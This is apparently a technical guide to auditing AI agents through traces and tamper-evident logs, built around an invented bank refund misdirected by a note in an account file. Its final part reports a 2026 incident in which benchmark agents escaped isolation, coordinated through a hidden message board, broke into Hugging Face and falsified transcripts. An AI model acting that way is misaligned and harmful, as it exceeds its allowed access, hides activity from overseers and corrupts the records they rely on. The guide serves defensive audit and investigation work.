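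A third-party tool may use a different tracing system, or may start a new trace to protect its users' privacy, which W3C allows, so the bank should log whatever request ID the supplier returns. The bank should also start a new trace when a message arrives from the public internet. W3C warns that an attacker can send forged trace IDs that collide with real ones and make the monitoring data unusable.

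Sub-agents often keep separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each record their own model and tool calls but don't pass the trace ID to one another. To follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each record of a call between agents include the caller's span and an ID for the whole workflow, as well as the identities and permissions.

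Batching causes a different problem, because one operation belongs to many requests and a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans in other traces, which works well for a job that posts fifty refunds at once. Links work less well for the serving engine, because a reply of 300 tokens passes through roughly 300 batches, and the other requests in the batch may change at any step. The engine could instead log the first and last step for each request and keep the batch sizes in a separate file.

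Matching records by time when an identifier is missing can blame the wrong sub-agent, for example when two sub-agents issue refunds in the same second. Wong and Chen argue that such an error can do more damage than an admitted gap. Their software links a command to a process only when it finds exactly one candidate. In their tests, it correctly made no link when there were several candidates, but it could still make a false link when the evidence for the right candidate was missing.

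The bank can also make the identifier compulsory. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, each workflow has one object containing an audit token and the user's identity and permissions, and every component rejects a request that arrives without it. A program that dropped the object would block the refund, so somebody would notice the missing object.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for AI

Joined spans are easier to search if every program uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines field names for calls to models and tools.

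| Fields | Contents | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.provider.name` | The type of operation, such as `chat`, and the model's supplier | Yes |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model requested and the model that replied | Yes, if available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.response.id` | IDs for the conversation and the reply | Yes, if available |
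| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Token counts | Yes, if available |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The full text sent to and from the model | No |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tool descriptions | No |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool received and returned | No |

All of these fields have the status "Development", so their names and structure may still change. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, found that the repository had no official release as of August 21. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) had found no public timetable for a stable version, but still considered the conventions a reasonable basis for new software.

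Two programs in the same trace can use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry asks existing tools to keep using their current version of its naming conventions unless someone switches them to the newer one, and some software has never used the standard names. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal for the website-building software Drupal, describes a module that labels the model `model`. An auditor who searched for `gen_ai.request.model` would miss its records. The bank should save the version of the conventions with the spans and keep a table that translates between versions.

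A correctly named field can still hold the wrong value. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program may record OpenAI as the provider when another company ran the model. The conventions describe the provider field as the recording software's best guess.

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, replies and tool arguments by default because they are often large and sensitive. For an audit, this is a bigger problem than the unstable names. Developers can put the text in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the span.

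With separate storage, a small program called a hook can receive the full text of each model call and upload it. OpenTelemetry says the hook should run even for calls whose traces the system will discard, so the bank could keep every conversation while sampling its traces. But the hook may change the text, and the stored copy would then differ from what the model read. OpenTelemetry also has not yet settled on a standard way to write the reference.

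The standard tool-call span also has no fields for the rule that permitted the call, the approval behind it or the refund ID, so the bank has to add its own.

### The refund as one trace

Suppose the bank had done all this before the $240 refund. In the invented trace below, times are in seconds after the customer's message. The bank has replaced account numbers with codes, and the same account always gets the same code.

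| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Time | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Harness | 0.0–8.0 | `invoke_agent refund-assistant` | Customer reports a duplicate $240 fee |
| 2 | 1 | Harness | 0.1–1.9 | `chat` | Model requests an account lookup |
| 3 | 1 | Harness | 1.9–2.3 | `execute_tool account_lookup` | Account K7 paid the fee; a note in the file mentions account P2 |
| 4 | 1 | Harness | 2.4–4.8 | `chat` | Model requests a $240 payment to P2 |
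| 5 | 1 | Harness | 4.8–5.7 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | $240 to P2; the tool reports success |
| 6 | 5 | Gateway | 4.9–5.6 | Policy check | $240 to P2; rule R1 permits it |
| 7 | 6 | Payment server | 5.0–5.5 | Ledger entry | $240 to P2 |
| 8 | 1 | Harness | 5.8–7.9 | `chat` | Model tells the customer the refund is on its way |

The auditor starts at the ledger entry and works backwards. The payment server, the gateway and the harness all handled a payment to P2, so none of them changed the account. The lookup correctly returned K7 as the account that paid the fee. P2 first appears as the recipient in span 4, so the faulty step is the second model call.

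The note in the file seems the most likely cause, and the auditor can test this with the reruns described earlier. The trace can't show who wrote the note, because someone may have added it weeks earlier. The auditor needs the account system's history for that.

Under OpenTelemetry's default settings, the content column would be almost empty. The auditor would see three model calls and two tool calls, all of normal length and none with an error, and couldn't tell which one went wrong. *Agent System Operations* (2026) also uses the example of a refund, in which three agents check the policy, call the tool and verify the result. It treats the inputs and outputs of every step as an essential part of the trace.

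Eight spans are easy to read, but an agent that works for hours may produce thousands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best model located the faults in only 11% of 148 traces. Current models would probably do better. The book's more lasting advice is to number the steps in order, so that a reader doesn't have to work out where each one begins, and to record the model and configuration versions.

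### The cost of keeping everything

Engineers often sample traces because they expect complete records to be too expensive. To check this for the bank, suppose its assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and each produces 12 spans, somewhat more than the refund did. A span takes up about 2 KB with metadata alone and 30 KB with the full text.

100,000 × 12 × 2 KB = 2.4 GB a day

100,000 × 12 × 30 KB = 36 GB a day

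36 GB × 183 days ≈ 6.6 TB

The 183 days match the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act will set for high-risk systems. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 6.6 TB would cost about $130 a month, which is little for a bank.

Tracing products can cost far more than storage. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* (2026) lists a developer plan from Fiddler AI at $0.002 per trace. At that price, the bank would pay $200 a day, or $36,600 over 183 days. The bank therefore has good reason to sample what it sends to such a product, but little reason to sample its audit trail.

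The bank can also reduce the volume without losing anything by storing each message once, as it does the system prompt, and referring to it afterwards by its hash. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assumes an illustrative 512 bytes per event for such records. At that size, the bank's 1.2 million daily spans would take about 0.6 GB, plus one copy of each message.

A sample is enough to measure performance. If the bank keeps 1% of its traces, it has 1,000 a day. If 5% of all requests take more than ten seconds, the share in the sample will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%, which is accurate enough to show a serious slowdown.

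Now suppose a fault sends 50 refunds to the wrong accounts. The chance that the bank has kept at least one of those traces is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

So it is more likely than not that the bank has no trace of the fault. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, it would need to keep about 6% of all traces, which would give it only about three of the 50. An engineer can often find a bug from three examples, but the bank owes all 50 customers an explanation, and three traces don't identify the other 47 customers.

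Sampling loses more records if each program samples independently. If the harness, the gateway and the payment server each keep a random 10% of requests, only one request in 1,000 will have records from all three. W3C warns that independent sampling fragments every trace. The bank can avoid this by basing the sampling decision on the trace ID, but sending audit events through a separate channel with no sampling is safer.

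### Private data in the log

A complete log contains everything customers typed and everything the tools returned, so it could do more harm in the wrong hands than the assistant itself. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide for developers, explains how to record full prompts and view them in a dashboard. Its sample command turns off the dashboard's login, which is fine on a developer's own computer, but on a live system it would let anyone who could reach the dashboard read customers' conversations. Some tools now have safer defaults. According to Agent Security Index, a version of the tracing tool Phoenix released on October 30, 2026 turns on authentication whenever other machines can reach it.

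The bank can *redact* private details before storing them, but it can't recover them later, and an auditor could easily need an account number, as in the refund example. Replacing the details with codes is often better, because the auditor can still see whether two accounts are the same. For account numbers, the bank should make the codes with a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key stored elsewhere. An ordinary hash isn't safe, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match.

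Codes work only for details the software can recognise. A customer might describe an illness or name a relative, and automatic redaction will miss some of these details, so the bank should also encrypt the text. It can use separate keys for content and metadata. The engineers who run the service would get the metadata key, because metadata is enough to find slow or failing requests. An investigator would need the content key to read a conversation.

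Access to the content key should require a logged approval. The investigator gives the complaint number and a reason, a second person approves, and the software unlocks that one conversation and records who read it. This procedure would have helped with Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, when privacy rules slowed engineers who needed to examine bad replies.

*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves the model's reasoning out of the log because it differs between models, it may contain private or proprietary information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. If the contract allows it, the encrypted copy of the reasoning recommended earlier can be stored with the other content.

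*Deletion* is harder because the bank must erase some data and keep other data. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, but makes exceptions for records that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. One trace can contain both kinds, such as a payment that the bank must record and a remark about the customer's divorce. If the bank encrypts each conversation with a separate key, deleting that key makes every copy of the text unreadable, including backups. The times, the refund ID and the ledger entry remain. Once the key is gone, nobody can check what the model read, so the bank shouldn't delete the key for a conversation involving a payment until the deadline for complaints has passed.

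A lawsuit can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper argued that the deleted conversations might contain evidence. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

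The case is a fair argument for logging less, since a court can't demand text that a company never stored. The bank can't log much less if it wants to explain its payments, but it could store full text only for conversations in which the assistant proposes a payment or changes an account. It also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular records, so that a dispute over one refund doesn't force it to keep every customer's conversations.

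### When monitoring overloads the system

Recording uses the same machines and networks as the work it records, so it can disrupt that work. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains how a new monitoring service made all of the company's services unavailable or severely degraded for more than four hours on December 11, 2024.

OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters of servers with Kubernetes, software that manages which programs run on which machines. Kubernetes has a control plane, which administers the cluster, and a data plane, which runs the programs, such as models. OpenAI installed a service to collect detailed measurements from the control plane. Its configuration made every machine send the control plane resource-intensive requests, and each request used more resources in a larger cluster. With thousands of machines sending them at once, the control plane failed in most of the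 large clusters.

The models could have continued without the control plane for a while, but programs relied on it to look up one another's addresses. Saved copies of the addresses kept the system working for about 20 minutes, which hid the fault while the installation spread to more clusters. OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster, where it caused no trouble. Before the release, engineers had checked how much processor time and memory it would use, but not how many requests it would send to the control plane.

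The engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They reduced the size of the clusters, blocked new requests and added capacity until they could access it. OpenAI then promised to install such changes in stages, to give engineers emergency access to the control plane, and to make the data plane less dependent on it.

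Monitoring can also slow a system without bringing it down. In Wong and Chen's tests on three tasks, their collector increased the median running time by 62% to 409%, so a ten-second task would take between 16 and 51 seconds. The operating-system monitor AgentSight added an average of 2.9% in different tests, so the choice of method matters a great deal. W3C warns that an attacker could add to the load by marking every request for recording, which could overwhelm the application or run up its owner's tracing bill.

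The bank should therefore decide in advance what happens when the log can't keep up. It can drop performance measurements, and should set a fixed limit on how much the software that collects them may send. The harness can instead write audit events to its own disk first and send them on when the central store is available, so a slow store doesn't delay customers. If it can't write to its own disk either, it should refuse payments but can probably still answer questions about opening hours.

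The local disk doesn't have to be large. At 36 GB a day, an interruption as long as OpenAI's would leave about 6.6 GB of records waiting, or perhaps three times that at the busiest time of day.

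## Detecting altered and missing records

The refund trace is good evidence only if all eight entries are genuine and none is missing. Records can fail in three ways, and each needs its own detection method.

| Failure | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a record later | An employee replaces the stranger's account, P2, with the customer's, K7 | A hash chain or Merkle tree, plus a copy of the latest hash outside the bank |
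| Nobody writes the record | A maintenance script pays a refund without going through the gateway | Sequence numbers, comparison of two layers' records, planted test events |
| The record is false when written | The harness logs a payment to K7 but sends the money to P2 | A second record from an independent layer |

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on that entry's content and on the hash before it:

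hashᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁)

Ojewale and colleagues' Python library works this way. H is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 32 bytes, and the first entry uses "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup: K7 paid the fee | GENESIS | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Payment: $240 to P2 | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
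| 3 | Message: refund on its way | 9c07 | e5d2 |

Suppose an employee changes P2 to K7 in entry 2 to hide the mistake. The library's checking program recalculates that entry's hash, gets 71be instead of 9c07, and reports the mismatch. If the employee also changes entry 2's recorded hash to 71be, the program finds a mismatch at entry 3, which still lists 9c07 as the previous hash.

A more careful employee would also recalculate entry 3's hash, changing it from e5d2 to, say, b840, and the whole log would pass the check. Only someone who had saved e5d2 where the employee couldn't reach it would notice. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor has an outside copy of the latest hash.

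*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a similar weakness. The researchers edited or deleted events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. A hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event, because no later event holds a hash to check it against.

### Proofs under a kilobyte

Hash chains are also slow to check. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving one event belonged to a chain of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. They used a Merkle tree, a structure Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, which reduced the proof to 3 KB.

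To build a Merkle tree from the refund's eight spans, the software hashes each span to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. It hashes the four results in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes those two together to get a single value, the root, which changes if any span changes.

An auditor who already has the root can check that span 7, the ledger entry, is in the log. The bank supplies the entry and three hashes: h8, h56 and h1234. The auditor then calculates:

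h7 = H(span 7)

h78 = H(h7, h8)

h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the root, the entry is in the log. The bank can't make up values to fit a false entry because of how hashes work. The auditor also doesn't need to read the other seven spans, which matters when they concern other customers.

Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. For a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for an agent log with 10,000 entries.

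A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the bank supplies h5678, and the auditor hashes the two together and compares the result with the new root. If someone had edited span 2 in the meantime, the new root would depend on a different h1234, and the bank couldn't produce a valid proof. Other sizes can need more hashes. Going from three entries to seven takes four, but a log of a billion entries never needs more than 31.

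Those figures follow from the rules in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that a website's owner can find any that a certificate company issued by mistake. Its trees are essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's.

These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry without being caught. The bank should therefore have somebody request proofs regularly, including for old entries.

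### Why the log needs outside witnesses

The bank could pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two logs. It could show the auditor a log in which the $240 went to K7 and show a regulator one in which it went to P2. Both logs would have valid roots and would only ever have entries added. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could get around their checks this way. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, chains and trees alone detected none of ten such forked logs, while comparison with previously published roots detected all ten.

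An operator who shows two readers conflicting versions of a log has to keep up the deception indefinitely. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a reader who has accepted one version will reject any later log that doesn't extend it. The two readers will discover the conflict if they compare their roots. But an auditor and a regulator may never think to do that, so it is better to give the job to a witness.

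A witness is an outside party that receives signed checkpoints, each containing the log's current size and root. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the witness adds its own signature only after checking that the new checkpoint extends the ones it signed before. One witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but the bank could send different versions of the log to different witnesses.

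Readers can prevent this by requiring signatures from a majority of witnesses. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* defines a signature format that lets readers check that enough witnesses have signed before they trust a proof.

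The witnesses also have to be independent of one another. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the whole network. A bank that used all 15 would still be relying on one organisation's reputation.

Unlike public certificate logs, the bank's log has to stay private. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that only the checkpoints leave the company. A witness would learn how large the log is and how fast it grows, but nothing about its contents. A witness that the bank runs itself would count only as a copy. A service that only timestamps checkpoints isn't enough either, because it would timestamp both versions of a forked log.

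The draft also requires the company to declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing checkpoint is noticeable. If the bank declares ten minutes, someone could still alter or backdate a recent entry for about that long, plus any delay at the witness. After the witness signs, the entry is fixed. But the witness can't tell whether the bank left a refund out of the log.

### What the protection costs

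*Agent Flight Recorder* combines all these techniques. It puts each event in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree from every 100 events, and publishes a root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for an ordinary log without protection. It therefore adds about 28 microseconds, not the 48 stated in the paper. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the software signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event. These figures come mostly from simulated agents. On five real coding runs with 38 events in all, the extra time was about 14 microseconds.

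Even 30 milliseconds is short compared with the 2.4-second model call that chose the refund's recipient. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash chain recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. Adding items to a list in memory was 93 times as fast, but the bank's 1.2 million spans a day average only 14 a second.

At the prices *Agent Flight Recorder* assumes, publishing 1,000 roots costs $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing one root a minute on the cheaper network would cost the bank about $3.30 a day. The paper recommends a public blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on whom to trust. A bank and its regulator can choose witnesses in advance instead.

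### Finding records that nobody wrote

*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log. An auditor can look for missing events in three ways.

*Sequence numbers* are the simplest method. PunkGo, the software that Zhang built to record agents on personal computers, numbers its entries without gaps, so if entry 1,044 follows entry 1,042, entry 1,043 is missing. But if a program numbers entries as it stores them, an event it never received leaves no gap, so the bank's gateway should number each call before sending the record to the log.

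Entries missing from the end of the log leave no gap in the numbering either, so the gateway should report its latest number at fixed intervals, even when it has handled no calls. If the bank runs several copies of the gateway, each needs its own counter, and the log should record every restart.

*Reconciliation* means comparing the records of two or more layers. The auditor should match individual refund IDs instead of comparing totals, because one missing entry and one duplicate cancel out in a total. For refunds the gateway approved or the ledger paid, the pattern of missing entries can help the auditor decide where to look.

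| Harness | Gateway | Ledger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Missing | The payment failed or is still in a queue |
| Missing | Present | Present | The harness lost its entry, or someone deleted it |
| Present | Missing | Present | The call bypassed the gateway, or the gateway's log lost it |
| Missing | Missing | Present | A script or an employee made the payment by another route |

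Some differences have harmless causes, such as a refund that the gateway approved just before midnight and the ledger recorded just after. The bank can also compare the number of model calls in the harness's log with the number on the provider's bill, since the provider has a good reason to count every call. Reconciliation can't find an event that is missing from every record, which can easily happen if the layers share a network connection that fails.

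*Planted events* test whether the log records what it should. Loki Canary, which Grafana describes in *Audit data propagation latency and correctness using Loki Canary*, writes artificial lines to a log and then queries the log store for them. This can show that the store is losing lines, but not that a payment tool failed to write one. To test the whole path from the assistant to the log store, the auditor should have the assistant issue small refunds to test accounts and then look for the entries.

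If the log misses a share p of events, the chance that it records all n test events is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the log misses 1% of events, the chance that it records all 300 test events is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 are in the log, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

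Even if every test event was recorded, a 1% limit allows for up to 200 missing entries a month when the assistant makes 20,000 payments. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 test events. If one of the original 300 test events is missing, the limit rises to about 1.6%, but the auditor has also found a defect and should look for its cause.

The calculation also depends on placing the events at random. If the log loses everything during a ten-minute restart each night, an auditor who tests only during office hours will never detect the loss. Even 300 tests at random times across all 24 hours have a 12% chance of missing those ten minutes.

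The result applies only to the kind of event tested. Testing three hundred successful refunds does not show whether the log records refused refunds, calls that time out or payments by a sub-agent, so each needs its own test. The auditor should also vary the wording of the requests, as in the test for missing Copilot entries.

Planted events work best against accidental faults. Someone who wants to hide a payment can log all the planted events correctly and leave out only that payment. The test accounts should therefore look like ordinary ones to the bank's staff. Reconciliation is more likely to catch a deliberate omission, because the person would have to remove the payment from every layer.

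### Records that were false from the start

If the harness writes that it paid K7 when it paid P2, a hash chain will preserve the false entry unchanged. Witnesses can't detect the error because they never see the contents. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program can add garbage to their log, and Mih forbids companies from presenting a witness's signature as evidence that a record is accurate.

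A process therefore shouldn't write the record that others use to check it. A faulty harness may log what it was supposed to do instead of what it did, and an attacker who controls the harness can log anything. Investigators of an incident involving AI agents in July 2026 had to deal with falsified transcripts. The gateway is better placed to record a payment request because it handles the request itself.

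The monitored process also shouldn't have direct access to the log, because an attacker who took over the process could erase the evidence, as with OpenClaw. The bank can let the harness send events to a separate logging service without letting it edit or delete them. The service should add the time, the sequence number and the sender's identity, which it should take from the sender's login. A compromised harness could still send false reports of its own actions, but it couldn't write an entry in the gateway's name.

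Zhang applies this principle in PunkGo, which treats the agent as untrusted and allows only a separate core program to add to the log. When an agent runs a program, though, the log entry copies a hash supplied by the requester, so that part of the record still relies on the requester. Someone with full administrator rights could also stop the core program and rebuild the log. Zhang leaves that threat to future work and suggests running the core program in an enclave and keeping copies of the root elsewhere.

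A digital signature doesn't solve the problem, because it proves only which key signed a record, not whether the record is true. A compromised harness would sign its false entry with a valid key. If the gateway and the ledger both recorded P2, an auditor would see the conflict at once, even if neither had signed its record.

Two records are much stronger evidence than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. If each is wrong about one payment in 1,000, both will be wrong about the same payment only about once in a million, and comparing them will still reveal the problem unless they contain the same error. But two logs with the same administrator, or two that copy the account number from the same message, can easily contain the same error. The auditor should ask where each layer's information came from before counting it as a second source. For a large payment, the receiving bank's record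 is better still, because nobody at the customer's bank can change it.

### An acceptance test for the log

The bank should run these tests before the assistant goes live and again after any change to the logging software. It should use test accounts and edit only a copy of the log.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Get a witness's signature on the latest checkpoint. Change a middle entry in one copy of the log and recalculate every later hash; delete the last entry from another copy | Comparison with the checkpoint exposes both changes | Either copy passes the check |
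| Ask for proof that today's log extends a checkpoint from 30 days ago | The proof matches the copy that an independent witness kept | The bank can't supply a proof, or it runs the only witness |
| Block one record from the gateway, then hold back checkpoints for longer than the declared interval | Staff receive an alert about each | Either goes unnoticed |
| Match 30 days of refund IDs across the harness, gateway and ledger | The bank has evidence to explain every difference | Any payment lacks a gateway decision, or a difference has no explanation |
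| Plant 300 events of each important kind at random times | Every event is in the log with the correct details | Any event is missing or wrong |
| Using the harness's and sandbox's logins, try to edit an entry, delete one and add one in the gateway's name | The logging service refuses and records every attempt | Any attempt succeeds or leaves no record |
| Make a test harness log a payment to K7 while it pays P2 | Reconciliation reports the conflict within a day | Nobody notices |

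## Reconstructing an incident from the records

A bank whose log passes all these tests can still spoil an investigation by doing the work in the wrong order. If engineers restart a faulty server before copying its disk, they may erase the only record of what it did. If an auditor starts by picking out the suspicious entries, the others may never be read.

| Step | What the auditor does for the refund |
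|---|---|
| Preserve | Copy logs, configurations and temporary files before anyone repairs or restarts anything, and suspend deletion |
| Define the scope | Write down the period, the deployments and the rule for selecting records |
| Collect from each layer | Get the ledger, gateway, harness, serving and start-up records |
| Align the times | Convert every record to one clock and correct for machines whose clocks were wrong |
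| Reconcile | Match refund IDs across the layers and list every entry without a partner |
| Explain | Test each possible cause, for example by rerunning the model call without the note in the file |
| State what is missing | List each gap and the conclusions it could change |

The auditor often has to repeat some steps because reconciliation can show that the scope was too narrow. This happened in two 2026 investigations, both far larger than a dispute over $240.

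### Three alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Some agents escaped, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated by leaving messages in a package store, an internal server meant only to supply them with software.

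OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message to May 12, two months before the break-in. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access, and three alerts followed.

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Something was scanning the research network for services it could reach | An ExploitGym run was using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
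| July 5 | The package store had failed under heavy traffic from agents | Agents had gained administrator control of the store | They took the store offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and installed a rebuilt version; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual requests came from accounts linked to the package store | The activity came from ExploitGym runs | They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

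Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. An attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert. According to OpenAI, that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI didn't find evidence of its models' involvement in the break-in until July 20, a week after the break-in had ended, while investigating the attack on its own systems.

Each alert looked like an infrastructure problem, and the responders treated it as one. In early July they closed the hole that the agents had used, but the agents still had the same reason to look for another. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and many agents kept trying other routes when they couldn't solve theirs. These 198 tasks are 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

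The responders to the June 27 alert had already identified the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of both its existence and its significance. It explains that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

The agents' written reasoning might have shown how the alerts were connected, but OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, not of models in research runs. OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff let the run continue even though they had most of the relevant facts.

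OpenAI's change to when staff should pause an activity may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects them to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, whereas in June somebody needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to pause a run.

The bank could easily have the same problem. Its security team might notice repeated calls at the gateway while customer service handles complaints and the finance team finds a discrepancy in the ledger. Whenever someone decides to leave the assistant running after an alert, the bank should log the decision like any other approval, with a name, a reason and an expiry date, so that whoever handles the next alert can find it.

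### Matching the records of two companies

Hugging Face investigated the same attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. But the records showed only what the attacker did, so Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was responsible or what its instructions were.

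OpenAI had the instructions and the reasoning but didn't know they belonged to this attack. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store.

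The address alone would have been weak evidence, since OpenAI was a customer and might have had innocent reasons to connect. The credentials and the storage account were much harder to explain innocently. The companies could make these matches because both had kept the exact values. If the bank replaces account numbers with codes, as recommended earlier, another company can't compare them with its own records, so someone who can recover the original numbers has to make the comparison.

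Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models through their providers' APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

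Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident, though it doesn't argue against safety filters. The bank could test the model it chooses on the logs of an old attack.

### What METR could establish

OpenAI also let in two outside investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work over three visits. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it did not include the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

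The investigators had a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which they reassembled to get over 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning and were often millions of tokens long. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

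OpenAI then supplied every transcript from the two models' ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board's location, whether or not the transcript looked suspicious. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced each one. It probably identified the agent behind six more, but not the action, and couldn't trace the last one.

From this, METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The test also doesn't cover agents that never used the board.

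The larger set changed the findings as well as the coverage. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was an agent's name.

**Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a web server's reply. If an agent saw time t₁ at step k₁ and time t₂ at step k₂, the estimated time t of a step k between them is

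t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, the estimate for step 230 is 14:15. This estimate assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow command can make it inaccurate.

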